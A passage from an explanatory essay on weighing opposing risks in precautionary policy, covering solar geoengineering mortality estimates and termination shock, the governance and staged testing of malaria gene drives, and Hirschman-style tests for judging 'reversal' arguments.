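| Effect of 1°C of cooling | Central estimate, deaths a year | 90% range |
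|---|---|---|
| Heat and cold | Over 400,000 fewer | 2.7 million fewer to 1.2 million more |
| Air pollution and ultraviolet light | 26,000 more | 19,000 fewer to 73,000 more |

Dividing 4 by 0.3 gives the study's best-known result, that the benefits are about 13 times the risks. But Harding and colleagues put the probability that the benefits exceed the risks at only 61%. Ignoring the sulphur deaths would raise it only to 65%. Nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the cooling itself would save lives, because it prevents deaths from heat but causes deaths from cold.

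The effect also varies by place. One degree of cooling lowers the annual death rate in Delhi by 4 per 100,000 and raises it in Boston by 14. On average, death rates fall for 65% of the world's population and rise for 35%. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this is partly a risk transfer, mostly from hot, poor regions to cold, rich ones.

The estimated effect on deaths also varies over time. A second model simulated the injected sulphur itself under very high emissions. With pollution deaths included, each degree of cooling caused 2 more deaths per 100,000 people a year in the 2040s but prevented 8 by the end of the century. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero. The main model's result depends on the assumptions that people will be richer by 2080 and will have adapted to their new climate. Without those assumptions, a degree of cooling would prevent 21 deaths per 100,000 instead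 of 4.

One half of the comparison is for 2080 and the other is for 2040. Harding and colleagues think this mismatch may overstate the sulphur deaths, since other air pollution will probably have fallen by 2080. Counting only the direct effects of the sulphur and the ultraviolet light would reduce the toll from 26,000 to 11,500.

More seriously, the comparison leaves out floods, failed harvests, infectious disease, war, weaker emissions cuts and a sudden end to the programme. Some of these would favour geoengineering and others count against it. Carlson and colleagues (2022), in *Solar geoengineering could redistribute malaria risk in developing countries*, project that geoengineering could protect people in the East African highlands from malaria but increase transmission in lowland sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia. Under extreme warming, some places would become too hot for malaria,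 and the number of people at risk is projected to fall by nearly one billion by 2070. Geoengineering would cancel that fall by cooling the planet.

Harding and colleagues warn that a favourable ratio is not enough to justify using geoengineering. Georgia Tech, where Harding works, was less careful when it announced that geoengineering could save "as many as 400,000 lives a year". That wording presents a central estimate as a maximum and leaves out the possibility of extra deaths, although the announcement also quotes Harding limiting the conclusion to "the risks we considered".

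### McLaren's criticisms

Duncan McLaren, a climate policy researcher who once ran Friends of the Earth Scotland, supports the call for a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. In *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering* (2023), he calls the Carnegie report the most developed attempt at a risk-risk analysis of the technology, but thinks this kind of work underestimates the dangers.

He complains first that analysts assume good government for geoengineering but not for emissions cuts. Their models usually have a single decision-maker who spreads the cooling carefully around the world, while governments fail to cut emissions. The same governments would run both policies, so analysts who expect them to fail at one need a reason to expect them to succeed at the other.

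Felgenhauer and colleagues' scenarios partly support this. In one, emissions fall deeply and only a little geoengineering is needed. In another, emissions fall moderately and geoengineering halves the warming. In the third, governments make few cuts and depend on more and more geoengineering. The report therefore includes a case where governments handle emissions badly, but even there somebody keeps the temperature on target for the rest of the century.

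McLaren also thinks that political and ethical dangers receive too little attention. The Carnegie report covers physical effects in about a dozen pages and social effects in about two. This mostly reflects the available research, and page counts do not measure importance. The report also says that a war or a sudden stop could be disastrous. But a reader who sees dozens of modelling results beside a few paragraphs on war may conclude that the physical risks matter more, when researchers have only found them easier to model.

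The Carnegie report's main comparison also leaves out alternatives to geoengineering. In Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering*, McLaren objects to treating geoengineering as the only way to avoid the remaining climate harm. Governments could cut emissions faster, remove more carbon dioxide or accept a temporary overshoot of their temperature goal. The report discusses these options, but the comparison holds them fixed and varies only whether geoengineering is added, so it cannot show whether governments would reduce risk more by putting the same effort into something else.

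Finally, none of the report's three scenarios shows geoengineering leaving the world worse off. This could happen even if nobody used it. Suppose governments would have limited warming to 2.4°C, but relax their emissions cuts because they expect to cool the planet by 1°C later. Warming is now heading for 2.9°C, which they plan to bring down to 1.9°C. If the technology proves unworkable, they are left with 2.9°C. An analyst who assumes the same emissions with and without geoengineering will miss this outcome. Felgenhauer and colleagues discuss the possibility, but they cite a review of ten studies that found no such weakening of emissions cuts. McLaren thinks analysts are too quick to treat this possibility as unlikely.

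### Termination shock

If solar geoengineering stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return rapidly, leaving people and wildlife little time to adapt. This is called termination shock. The shock would be larger if the programme had masked more warming, so it would be worst if governments had relied on geoengineering instead of cutting emissions.

Whether this danger is enough to reject geoengineering depends on the decision rule. Suppose that living with the remaining climate change is a loss of 60, successful geoengineering reduces this to 20, and a termination shock raises it to 100. If the chance of a shock is one in ten, the average loss with geoengineering is 28, so an analyst who compares average losses would recommend it. An analyst who uses maximin compares only the worst outcomes, 100 with geoengineering and 60 without, and would reject it even if the chance of a shock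 were one in a million.

But the worst outcome without geoengineering might also be much worse than a loss of 60. If warming could pass a tipping point and cause a loss of 110, maximin would favour geoengineering. An analyst can therefore determine the answer through the choice of scenarios, by comparing a termination shock with ordinary warming or a tipping point with a well-run programme.

The Carnegie report treats the risk of termination shock as very low, relying on a 2018 paper by Andy Parker and Peter Irvine. McKinnon sets out and attacks their argument in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*. Parker and Irvine point out that temperatures would not jump as soon as the flights stopped, so there would be no shock if someone resumed them within a few months. Countries could therefore spread the equipment around the world, guard it and keep spare aircraft. They could also end the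 programme safely by phasing it out over fifty years for each degree of cooling.

McKinnon replies that these measures would require states and companies to trust one another for decades, perhaps centuries. An owner of spare equipment could also gain control of the world's temperature by restarting the flights, so a rival might sabotage the existing programme to take over. She concludes that precautions against a shock could make one more likely.

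Sabotage of this kind might not cause a shock, because an attacker who wanted control would have a strong reason to resume the flights. The danger is greater if several rivals keep destroying one another's equipment, or if a war leaves nobody able to fly. McKinnon admits that nobody knows how likely such a breakdown is. Her argument shows that the report's "very low" depends on a political forecast as well as on physics, but not that termination shock is probable.

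### Side harms without side benefits

In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, published twenty years before the Carnegie report, the lawyers Rascoff and Revesz (2002) described a different bias. They argued that analysts of American regulations counted the new dangers a rule created but ignored the other dangers it happened to reduce. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust made the air cleaner, as intended, but also greatly reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analysis that left out those prevented deaths would make the rule look worse than it was.

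The review process reinforced the bias. Agencies tended to focus on the danger they were regulating and overlook both side harms and side benefits. Courts and the White House office that reviewed regulations then paid more attention to the side harms, which helped a rule's opponents. Graham had become head of that office in 2001. Rascoff and Revesz wanted to keep risk-risk analysis, but proposed that agencies look for side benefits as carefully as side harms.

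Felgenhauer and colleagues follow this advice for geoengineering by listing its side benefits in their tables, but the tables do not do the same for the alternative, faster emissions cuts. Burning less coal reduces deadly air pollution as well as warming, while geoengineering would leave that pollution in the air. The mortality study has a similar gap. It found no evidence that a degree of cooling from geoengineering saves fewer people from heat and cold than a degree achieved by cutting emissions, but this comparison leaves out the lives that cleaner air would save.

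### The defenders' reply

Felgenhauer and colleagues answer that people who refuse to compare risks still face those risks. A government that rejects geoengineering without analysis makes the same choice as one that rejects it after analysis, but knows less about what it is giving up. They also say the difficulties of predicting side effects and weighing different kinds of harm arise in any method of judging policy. Analysts can include ethical concerns in the comparison even if they cannot quantify them.

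SRM360's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (2025), which Irvine and Felgenhauer wrote with Linus Boselius, compares the decision to choosing chemotherapy. The drug cisplatin can damage the kidneys and cause permanent hearing loss, but patients accept it because the cancer may be worse. The article concedes that many social and political risks are hard to quantify, but says a full analysis must include them. It adds that this also applies to the risks of warming, since a hotter world might also have more wars.

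The analogy shows why side effects alone are not a reason to reject a treatment. It is less helpful on the points McLaren raises. Doctors have trial results for cisplatin, and the patient who takes the risk also stands to benefit. The prospect of geoengineering might lead governments to emit more, whereas having the drug available does not make the cancer grow.

These replies defend comparing risks in general, which McLaren agrees is worth doing. He objects to comparisons that include only some of the possible outcomes.

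### Corrections both camps could accept

Much of the dispute could be settled by filling in a larger table.

| | Emissions cuts succeed | Emissions cuts fail |
|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | Limited warming | Severe warming, perhaps tipping points |
| Geoengineering works as planned | Lower peak warming, with some side effects | A large programme that must continue for a very long time |
| Geoengineering goes wrong | Conflict or disrupted rainfall, but a smaller termination shock | Conflict or a large termination shock, with high carbon dioxide |

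Supporters of geoengineering can make it look safe by comparing a programme that works as planned with failed emissions cuts, while opponents can make it look reckless by comparing a programme that goes wrong with successful cuts. A fair analysis would cover all six cells and estimate how likely each one is, including whether geoengineering makes failed emissions cuts more likely. It would also compare the worst cases on each side, as McLaren recommends.

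Both camps agree that geoengineering cannot remove every climate risk. Analysts should therefore count as its benefit only the harm it could prevent, which excludes nearly all ocean acidification. They should also include faster emissions cuts and other alternatives as separate options, with their side harms and side benefits. Where nobody can estimate a probability, as with war, analysts can describe how the harm would come about and how much it would have to matter to change the conclusion.

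McLaren wants governments to repeat the analysis before expanding research, again before allowing large experiments, and again before any deployment. He also wants the people most exposed to the dangers to take part. Their participation matters in practice because officials in Boston and Delhi could accept all the mortality study's numbers and still disagree about whether to cool the planet.

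## Gene drives: staged release, reversibility and consent

Cooling the planet might save lives in Delhi but cause deaths in Boston. A gene drive against malaria would divide people less sharply, because most of the people who would live with its side effects are now at risk of dying of the disease. The two dangers are still hard to compare. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people every year, whereas a gene drive might cause no harm or irreversible harm.

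### How a gene drive spreads

A parent with one copy of a gene normally passes it to about half of its offspring. An engineered gene drive raises that share towards 100%. Most designs use CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Grieger, Wiener and Kuzma (2024), in *Improving risk governance strategies via learning*, explain the mechanism, which works like this in a mosquito:

1. Engineers insert a package of genes into a chromosome. It holds the instructions for a cutting enzyme and for a guide molecule that leads the enzyme to a particular stretch of DNA.
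2. The modified mosquito mates with a wild one. Their offspring get one chromosome with the package and one without.
3. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the chromosome that lacks the package.
4. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the other chromosome, package included.
5. Nearly all the eggs or sperm now carry the drive, and the same thing happens in the next generation.

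If the copying works in a fraction *c* of these cells, a parent with one copy passes on the drive with probability (1 + *c*)/2. This probability is 50% if copying never works and 97.5% if it works in 95% of the cells.

A simple model of how fast a drive can spread assumes random mating, perfect copying and no harm to the insects. If a share *x* of chromosomes lacks the drive in one generation, a share *x*² lacks it in the next. When released mosquitoes make up 1% of the population, the drive is on about 2% of chromosomes after one generation, 28% after five and 92% after eight, whereas an ordinary gene would stay at 1%.

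Real drives do less well, because a cell sometimes repairs the cut without copying the package. The repair can leave an altered sequence that the guide no longer matches, and mosquitoes that inherit it are resistant to the drive. If the drive harms its carriers, resistant mosquitoes will have more surviving offspring, and the drive may die out.

Malaria researchers are working on two kinds of gene drive. One makes female mosquitoes infertile, so the population collapses. The other leaves the mosquitoes alive but stops them from passing on the malaria parasite. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* reports that a drive of the first kind wiped out small captive populations in eight to 12 generations and also worked in large cages in Italy in 2021.

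Drives also differ in how far they can spread. A self-sustaining drive needs only a few founders to keep spreading, while a self-limiting drive eventually dies out. In one self-limiting design, engineers put the enzyme and the guide RNA in different parts of the genome and let only one of them copy itself. The other follows ordinary inheritance and becomes rare, which stops the drive. Threshold drives spread only if the released insects make up a large enough share of the population, so the drive would not persist in the next valley if only a few insects strayed there.

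Self-limiting gene drives are safer, but health workers would have to keep releasing mosquitoes. Much of the appeal of gene drives for poor countries is that a self-sustaining one would go on working without a yearly budget, although its persistence also makes it hard to recall.

### Malaria deaths and irreversible spread

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that malaria caused 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, as Global Issues' *Malaria* (2025) reports. Africa has 95% of the burden, and about three quarters of those who die there are under five, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. These figures imply that malaria kills roughly 435,000 African children under five each year.

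Opponents fear that a drive will spread further than intended. According to Grieger and colleagues, the engineered genes might pass into related species, animals that eat the target species might lose their prey, or something more harmful might replace the target species. *Technology Governance*, a 2016 article in *Science* by Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues, discusses a drive meant to rid an island of invasive mice. The drive could threaten populations of the same mouse elsewhere and, in principle, alter the entire species.

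The danger looks smaller for malaria mosquitoes. Target Malaria, a research consortium developing gene drives for use in Africa, names four target species out of more than 3,500 mosquito species. It has an interest in reassuring people, but nobody disputes that most mosquitoes do not carry malaria. Losing one or two species from a region would be permanent but not necessarily catastrophic, and opponents would need to show how it could become so. Part of their worry is ignorance in the strict sense, that an ecosystem might respond in a way nobody has thought of.

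Supporters can easily show that malaria is catastrophic, but they still have to show that a gene drive would reduce it. The precautionary arguments for and against release are more evenly matched for species with a larger role in their ecosystems, though the danger of not using a drive is usually smaller in those cases too. Invasive mice, for example, kill few people.

### The moratorium campaign and the 2018 decision

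In the summer of 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, which supported continued research but not early release. About 170 civil society organisations instead called for a complete halt to the technology's development, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *The precautionary principle and the development of gene drive technology* (2021). They took their case to the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, who met in Cancún that December. Some governments were sympathetic, but Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* reports that the final agreement only urged caution in field tests.

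The parties returned to the question in November 2018 in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, with a draft that would have had governments refrain from any release, including experimental ones. The Royal Society (2018), Britain's national academy of science, called this circular, since people would be waiting for knowledge while stifling the research that could provide it. That objection is fair against the total halt the campaigners had sought, but weaker against the 2018 draft, which would have left laboratory work alone and stopped only research that requires releasing insects. Such releases are the only way to learn much of what people want to know, but they are also the only way the harm could occur.

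African governments argued against a moratorium, which made it hard to present the dispute as one between rich countries' scientists and everyone else. Earlier that year, an African Union panel on emerging technologies had identified gene-drive mosquitoes as a promising option for malaria control. African ministers and the Union's Executive Council later endorsed the recommendation, according to a post by Unitaid, a global health agency.

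The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity reached a compromise in their 2018 decision *Synthetic biology*. They called on governments to apply a precautionary approach and to consider releases, even experimental ones, only if scientists had assessed the risks case by case, measures were in place to avoid or minimise harm, and, "where appropriate", the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected had been "sought or obtained" in accordance with national circumstances and law.

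Both sides could accept this wording because it leaves so much open. Jim Thomas of ETC Group, which had campaigned for the moratorium, told Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* that the decision let communities "step on the brakes". But a government that seeks consent, is refused and goes ahead anyway has arguably still met the condition. GMWatch (2018), a campaign site, expected further delay because guidance on risk assessment would take years to write, and it did. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity decision, the parties to the convention's biosafety protocol welcomed that guidance only in 2024, and it is voluntary.

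### Events since 2018

In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), including governments and environmental groups, voted down a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and adopted a policy of judging uses of synthetic biology case by case. The moratorium vote was close, even though some conservationists hope to use gene drives to save endangered species. A year later, at a conference in Yerevan, governments adopted new decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

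A suspension in Burkina Faso slowed the work more than any of these votes did. In August 2025, after years of preparing a staged programme there, Target Malaria released a small number of mosquitoes modified to produce mostly male offspring. The mosquitoes carried no gene drive, and the project had biosafety, environmental and local community approvals, but the national authorities ordered it to suspend its activities. Mali had already left the consortium for reasons that remain unclear, according to Gen-ethisches Netzwerk's *Neocolonial Experiment*.

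Research continues in other African countries. Think Global Health reports that researchers at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute and Imperial College London have made the first gene-drive-capable mosquitoes in Africa and shown in containment that they hinder locally circulating malaria parasites. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with a University of California team. Target Malaria is still working in Uganda with strains that carry no drive. Researchers in Djibouti also plan to study modified mosquitoes without a drive. The findings should inform larger studies, according to LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*. As of August 2026, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito in Africa.

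### Off ramps rather than barricades

Kaebnick and colleagues, who had served on the National Academies committee or its staff, argue that precaution need not mean a moratorium. They think the possible benefits are too important to justify prohibiting research, but that committing to a release too quickly would be unacceptable because of the possible harms. They recommend a route with "checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades".

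The route requires researchers and regulators to do four things. They must treat a proposed release as a question of values as well as science, asking how serious the problem is and what else might solve it. They must also involve the public, assess the ecological risks, and test in phases, with criteria written in advance for each study to decide whether to go on to the next phase.

The National Academies did not set these criteria because a drive for mosquitoes needs different criteria from a drive for mice. The last column of the table shows what they might be.

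| Stage | What it tests | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory cages | Whether the drive copies itself and has the intended effect | Resistance appears quickly, or the enzyme cuts the wrong DNA |
| Large enclosures | Whether modified insects survive and mate in more natural conditions | Modified males cannot compete with wild ones |
| Small open release | How far the insects travel and what happens to other species | Engineered genes turn up in another species |
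| Wider release with monitoring | Whether malaria falls and the effect lasts | Malaria does not fall, or another disease carrier moves in |

Staging avoids the symmetry by replacing one choice between two dangers with a series of smaller choices. A government can approve a cage experiment without deciding whether it will ever allow a release. Each stage produces information while leaving the next decision open, which is the option value of research. The early stages also clearly pass Steel's consistency test, since a cage experiment has very little chance of causing an ecological catastrophe and does not delay a cure.

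Off ramps are useful only if somebody is prepared to take them. Kaebnick and colleagues warn of an "innovation thrill", the excitement of making something work, which can carry a technology from the laboratory to the field as unreasonably as panic can stop it. It helps to write the criteria in advance, before people have spent ten years on a project. Independent trials also help. Think Global Health argues that developers should supply mosquitoes and safety data but should not also sponsor the trials and judge the results. The last stage also needs a monitoring system, and Grieger and colleagues found that nobody had proposed a formal monitoring programme for gene drives.

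Burkina Faso's government stopped the project at a stage that could not have released a gene drive, after the project had passed the formal checks. Phased testing therefore does not protect a project from politics, and may even expose it sooner, because each stage gives opponents another chance to object. Kaebnick and colleagues could reply that they require public involvement, and that a project that has lost its government's support has failed that requirement even if it has passed the formal checks.

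### Is there a small final test?

Opponents of gene drives object that a self-spreading organism cannot be tested on a small scale first, the way a drug company can try a medicine on fifty people before selling it to millions. The Rathenau Instituut notes that no one can currently keep modified organisms within a national border, so a "small open release" of a self-sustaining drive may slowly become a full release.

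Making a gene drive release smaller mostly delays the drive's spread. In a simple model, releasing a hundred times fewer mosquitoes, so that they make up 0.01% of the population instead of 1%, delays the point at which the drive reaches 90% of chromosomes by fewer than seven generations. For a mosquito in the tropics, that can be less than a year. The drive would move much more slowly through a wild population spread over hundreds of kilometres, and a small founding group might die out by chance.

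Researchers have several partial answers. They can first release strains that cannot spread, as Target Malaria did, to learn how the insects move and survive. They can use a self-limiting or threshold drive in the field before a self-sustaining one, or work on a remote island. Each option leaves something untested. A strain that disappears after a few months cannot show how a drive will evolve over decades, and boats carry mosquitoes to and from islands.

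Some researchers are also developing reversal drives, which would spread through the population and overwrite the first drive. Grieger and colleagues point out that this might restore the original DNA without restoring the ecosystem. Using a reversal drive would also mean releasing a second gene drive to correct one that had failed.

The objection therefore succeeds against only one stage of the plan, the first open release of a self-sustaining drive. Regulators can stop before then and lose little, but the decision to release is close to final, so they should demand correspondingly strong evidence from the earlier stages. Those stages need not be forbidden, but regulators should state in writing before they start that completing them creates no presumption in favour of release.

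### What would a ten-year delay cost?

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who first proposed using CRISPR to build gene drives for wild populations, has put a number on delay. He asked the journalist Dylan Matthews to suppose that one of them said something that made African countries 1% less likely to work with Target Malaria, and that this created a 1% chance of a ten-year delay. The expected cost, he said, would be 25,000 children dead of malaria. The sum must be:

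1% × 10 years × 250,000 deaths a year = 25,000 deaths

The last WHO figures would give a higher answer. With 435,000 young children dying in Africa each year, the cost is 43,500.

Esvelt meant this as a plea for care. He feared that a reckless scientist or a misleading article would provoke a backlash and set the whole field back. His fear had some basis. In 2002 Zambia's government refused 35,000 tons of food aid during a famine because the food might be genetically modified. But the same calculation, of a kind also used in arguments about AI, can easily be turned against caution. If a 1% chance of a ten-year delay means 25,000 expected deaths, a moratorium that certainly lasts ten years means 2.5 million. That conclusion holds only if the drive works, nothing else reduces malaria in the meantime and the delay doesn't make the release safer.

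The evidence on gene drives comes from cages and enclosures, so nobody yet knows whether a drive would work outdoors. *Mosquitoes are a choice* (Rosen, 2026) begins from the claim that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease "already exists" and people need only be brave enough to use it, which for gene drives goes beyond that evidence. Much of the research concerns one species, *Anopheles gambiae*, but several others also spread malaria in Africa, so a drive that wiped out only one of them could leave many deaths unprevented.

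The second assumption is also doubtful, though it could be wrong in either direction. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) credits the global malaria response with preventing 1 million deaths in 2024. By April 2026, 25 countries were introducing malaria vaccines, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). Burkina Faso, where the government had stopped the mosquito project, reported that malaria deaths fell 44% between 2024 and 2025, from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026).

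Elsewhere malaria is getting worse. Cases rose by 2.9 million in Ethiopia between 2023 and 2024, an insecticide-resistant mosquito from Asia is spreading through African cities, and the world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion. Sands (2025), in *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, expected the 2025 figures to show more deaths. He runs the Global Fund, which raises money to fight malaria, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but the rise in cases is real. If deaths keep rising, Esvelt's calculation understates the harm from a delay. The prospect of a gene drive could also affect the toll if donors spent less on nets because they expected the drive to solve the problem. Grieger and colleagues cite experiments on the equivalent worry about aerosols, in which people offered the technology invested more in cutting emissions. They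 note that similar research on gene drives is lacking.

To see how much the first two assumptions matter, suppose that the drive has an even chance of working, that it would prevent half of the deaths if it did, and that other measures will have lowered the toll by 30%. The expected deaths from a 1% chance of delay then fall from 43,500 to about 7,600. These percentages are invented, and other plausible ones would give a very different answer. But even with these percentages, if a ten-year delay were certain, it would lead to about 760,000 expected deaths, so supporters can show that waiting is dangerous without relying on Esvelt's full figure.

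The third assumption matters most for policy, and Esvelt would reject it. Suppose a developer could save two years by skipping a field trial, but at a 10% risk of an accident or scandal that shut down the field for 30 years. The expected loss would be three years, more than the two saved. With these numbers, the trial is worth the delay if it lowers the risk of a shutdown by more than about 7 percentage points. A moratorium without research can't be justified this way, because people know little more when it ends than when it began.

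### Reversibility compared with aerosols

Gene drives and stratospheric aerosols are both released in one place but affect people far away. Grieger and colleagues, including Jonathan Wiener, who helped devise risk-risk analysis, found that the two technologies differ most in how they spread and whether anyone can stop them.

| | Stratospheric aerosols | Self-sustaining gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Only from what aircraft inject | By itself, as the insects breed |
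| Upkeep | Repeated flights for as long as people want the cooling | One or a few releases |
| How to stop it | Stop flying; the particles fall out in a year or two | Release a reversal drive, if one works |
| Danger in stopping | Rapid warming if carbon dioxide has kept rising | The disease may return |
| What may remain | Some effects on the environment | Altered genes and changes to the ecosystem |

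Aerosols look much more reversible than gene drives, but that depends on what has happened since they were first used. A government that stops after two years gives up very little, while one that stops after fifty years of rising emissions may cause a termination shock. Peterson and Nicholson (2026), in *First Comes the Science*, write that this turns "reversible" into "its own kind of trap". A government can still stop, but the harm from stopping may grow every year.

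Releasing a self-sustaining drive takes away most of that choice, but it also makes people less dependent on later governments. A war or a bankrupt health ministry would not stop the drive, though either could ground the aircraft that spray aerosols. Before releasing a drive, a government has to be right about the biology. Experiments can help more with that than with predicting politics over many decades, which a government considering aerosols has to do.

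A self-limiting drive falls between the two. If the releases stop, the mosquito population recovers and malaria comes back, possibly among people who have lost some of their immunity. That would be a serious local harm, but health workers could respond with nets, drugs and vaccines.

Delaying the release of a gene drive can also cause irreversible harm, as postponing emissions cuts can. Even if a government later lifts a moratorium, children will have died of malaria while it was in force.

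### Who can consent?

Once a gene drive has spread through the local mosquitoes, nobody living there can opt out of it the way a volunteer can refuse to join a drug trial or drop out later. Consent therefore has to be collective, and it is unclear whose consent is enough. In Burkina Faso, the national authorities overruled local communities that had agreed. Another government might proceed despite a village's refusal.

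Borders make this harder. The Cartagena Protocol, the biosafety treaty attached to the Convention on Biological Diversity, has 173 parties, and Grieger and colleagues think it may be the most important venue for governing gene drives. The protocol requires that a country receive enough information to decide whether to accept a modified organism before the organism crosses its border. This works better for seed shipments than for insects, which can fly across a border on their own. A supplementary agreement provides for liability if modified organisms cause damage across a border, but it has only 54 parties.

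If every affected community had a veto, a single refusal could block a release across a whole region, and families elsewhere who wanted the drive would go on losing children to malaria. Consent rules apply to releasing a gene drive but not to leaving malaria as it is, so they favour the status quo even though they look neutral. Young children have the most to lose if malaria continues, but they cannot speak for themselves, and nobody can tell in advance which of them a release would save.

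Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic engineering, calls the African projects a neocolonial experiment, although it notes that national research institutions take part. The charge is serious where foreign funders choose both the problem and the remedy. A worldwide moratorium would be open to a similar complaint, because it would take the decision away from African governments that want to keep the option.

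The people who would face the risks of a gene drive against malaria are mostly the same people who face the disease, so they can weigh one risk against the other. A neighbouring country with little malaria, however, would share the ecological risk for hardly any benefit. The risks and benefits would also fall on different people in the case of the island mice, where the islanders would gain and people on the mainland would bear the risk.

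The design of the drive can remove some of these conflicts. If a threshold drive works as intended, one country can use it without deciding for its neighbours, because the few mosquitoes that cross the border will not establish it there. Citizens can also change their minds, since releasing enough wild mosquitoes would push the drive back below its threshold. However, a threshold drive requires a larger initial release and gives less help to neighbouring countries, including any that wanted the drive but could not afford their own.

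## Tests for telling a sound reversal from a rhetorical one

People who want to release a gene-drive mosquito and people who want to stop them can both say that they are preventing a disaster. The tests below assess the argument rather than who stands to gain from it, because someone can profit from an argument and still be right. A company that owns a reactor has an obvious reason to warn that closing it will mean more coal smoke, and economists found that Germany's closures did have that effect. Self-interest is still a good reason to check the evidence closely.

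### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Reversals are much older than the precautionary principle. The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, studied how people opposed the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state. He found that opponents usually accepted a reform's goal but argued that the reform would achieve the opposite (perversity), change nothing (futility) or endanger something people had already won (jeopardy).

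All of these arguments turn up in disputes about precaution. The claim that closing reactors kills more people than it saves is a perversity argument. The claim that a desperate government would use geoengineering even if research on it had been banned is a futility argument, and a manufacturer who says that a new rule on chemicals will undo decades of prosperity is making a jeopardy argument. Opponents of new technologies use the same arguments. Those who fear that geoengineering will weaken emissions cuts, for example, fear a perverse effect.

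Hirschman thinks that perverse effects exist but are much rarer than people claim. In early nineteenth-century England, critics of poor relief said that it created the poverty it was supposed to relieve. Parliament restricted relief to workhouses designed to deter applicants, which caused such anger that the argument was discredited for a long time. In Colombia, a 1936 land reform aimed to turn tenants into owners, but most local accounts say that landowners evicted the tenants instead. Hirschman reviewed the historical record and concluded that these accounts were unfair and that the law had done some good. He argues that side effects more often take away part of the benefit. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to increase total deaths.

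Hirschman chose these examples himself, so they cannot show how common perverse effects are. He also argues that such effects should be rare because officials revise most policies repeatedly and can correct one that backfires. This reasoning does not apply to a single irreversible decision, such as releasing a self-sustaining gene drive, so his presumption against perverse effects is weakest where a catastrophe is possible.

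He also notes that the same critic cannot easily argue both perversity and futility. If every laboratory ignores a moratorium on gene drives, the moratorium will not delay a cure for malaria. Someone who makes both complaints needs to explain how both can be true. For example, careful laboratories might obey the moratorium while reckless ones ignore it.

Naming the type of argument does not refute it. Sunstein writes in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) that people often use Hirschman's three arguments without evidence, including against "nudges" (small changes such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out). Chater and Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists he had criticised, reply in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended* (2022) that their doubts about nudges come from reviews of trials. They add that saying a measure backfires "is not reactionary when it is true". They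 also argue that nudges can themselves help opponents of reform by distracting people from larger reforms.

### The seven tests

These questions help to show whether a reversal deserves to be taken seriously:

1. Does the harm of restraint meet the same plausibility threshold as the harm of acting?
2. Does the harm of restraint have a stated mechanism and size?
3. Would the restraint that people have actually proposed cause this harm, or only a permanent ban?
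4. Does the argument count other ways of avoiding the harm?
5. Would the proposed action in fact reduce the harm?
6. Does the argument compare reversibility on both sides?
7. Would the speaker accept the same form of argument where it hurts their own case?

Some of these questions come from the literature. The question about plausibility is Steel's consistency test, and the one about reversibility extends Arrow and Fisher's work on option value. The Wingspread statement already called for examining alternatives. The last question is close to a demand by the law professor Ilya Somin, which Kiesling reports in *Somin and Lambert on the Responsible Use of the Precautionary Principle*. Somin complains that people apply the principle to whichever danger they like, and wants those who use it for environmental policy to apply it to that policy's effects too.

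The questions about mechanism, the actual restraint and whether the action would work are a synthesis, drawn from mistakes in the disputes over reactors, aerosols and mosquitoes. The choice of these seven questions is also a synthesis, and nobody has measured how well they work as a set. An argument that passes all seven deserves weight, but the danger on the other side may still be greater.

### Holding both harms to the same threshold

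People can make a precautionary argument support whichever side they prefer by demanding strong evidence for one danger and accepting any story about the other. To apply the same threshold to both, they need to describe the evidence for each in the same terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists criteria from the philosopher David Resnik, including whether a feared harm has precedents, resembles known cases and fits with the rest of what scientists know. Malaria deaths easily meet these criteria, but the harm of a moratorium on gene drives is only the deaths that a drive would have prevented, and nobody has yet shown that a drive works outdoors.

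Resnik also points out that a harm can be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly never happen. Two harms can therefore pass the same threshold and still differ enormously in probability, so someone has to compare them afterwards.

This test can mislead when scientists have studied one danger for much longer than the other, because a lack of evidence for a danger is reassuring only if somebody has looked for it. In 1930 a chemist comparing chlorofluorocarbons with the poisonous refrigerants they replaced would have found plenty of evidence against the old chemicals and none against the new ones.

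### Stating how restraint does harm, and how much

In a later essay in The American Prospect, Hirschman describes a plan to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages. A memorandum listed ways the plan might backfire: unmarried men might work off the books, move to another state under a new name, or press their partners to have abortions. Hirschman comments that people learn very little about how common these reactions would be by imagining them.

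Other people can check a claim that states its mechanism. The economists who studied Japan's nuclear shutdown attributed the extra deaths to cold homes, so they could check whether those deaths came in cold weather. People can't check "regulation costs lives" in this way until someone specifies whose lives are lost and how.

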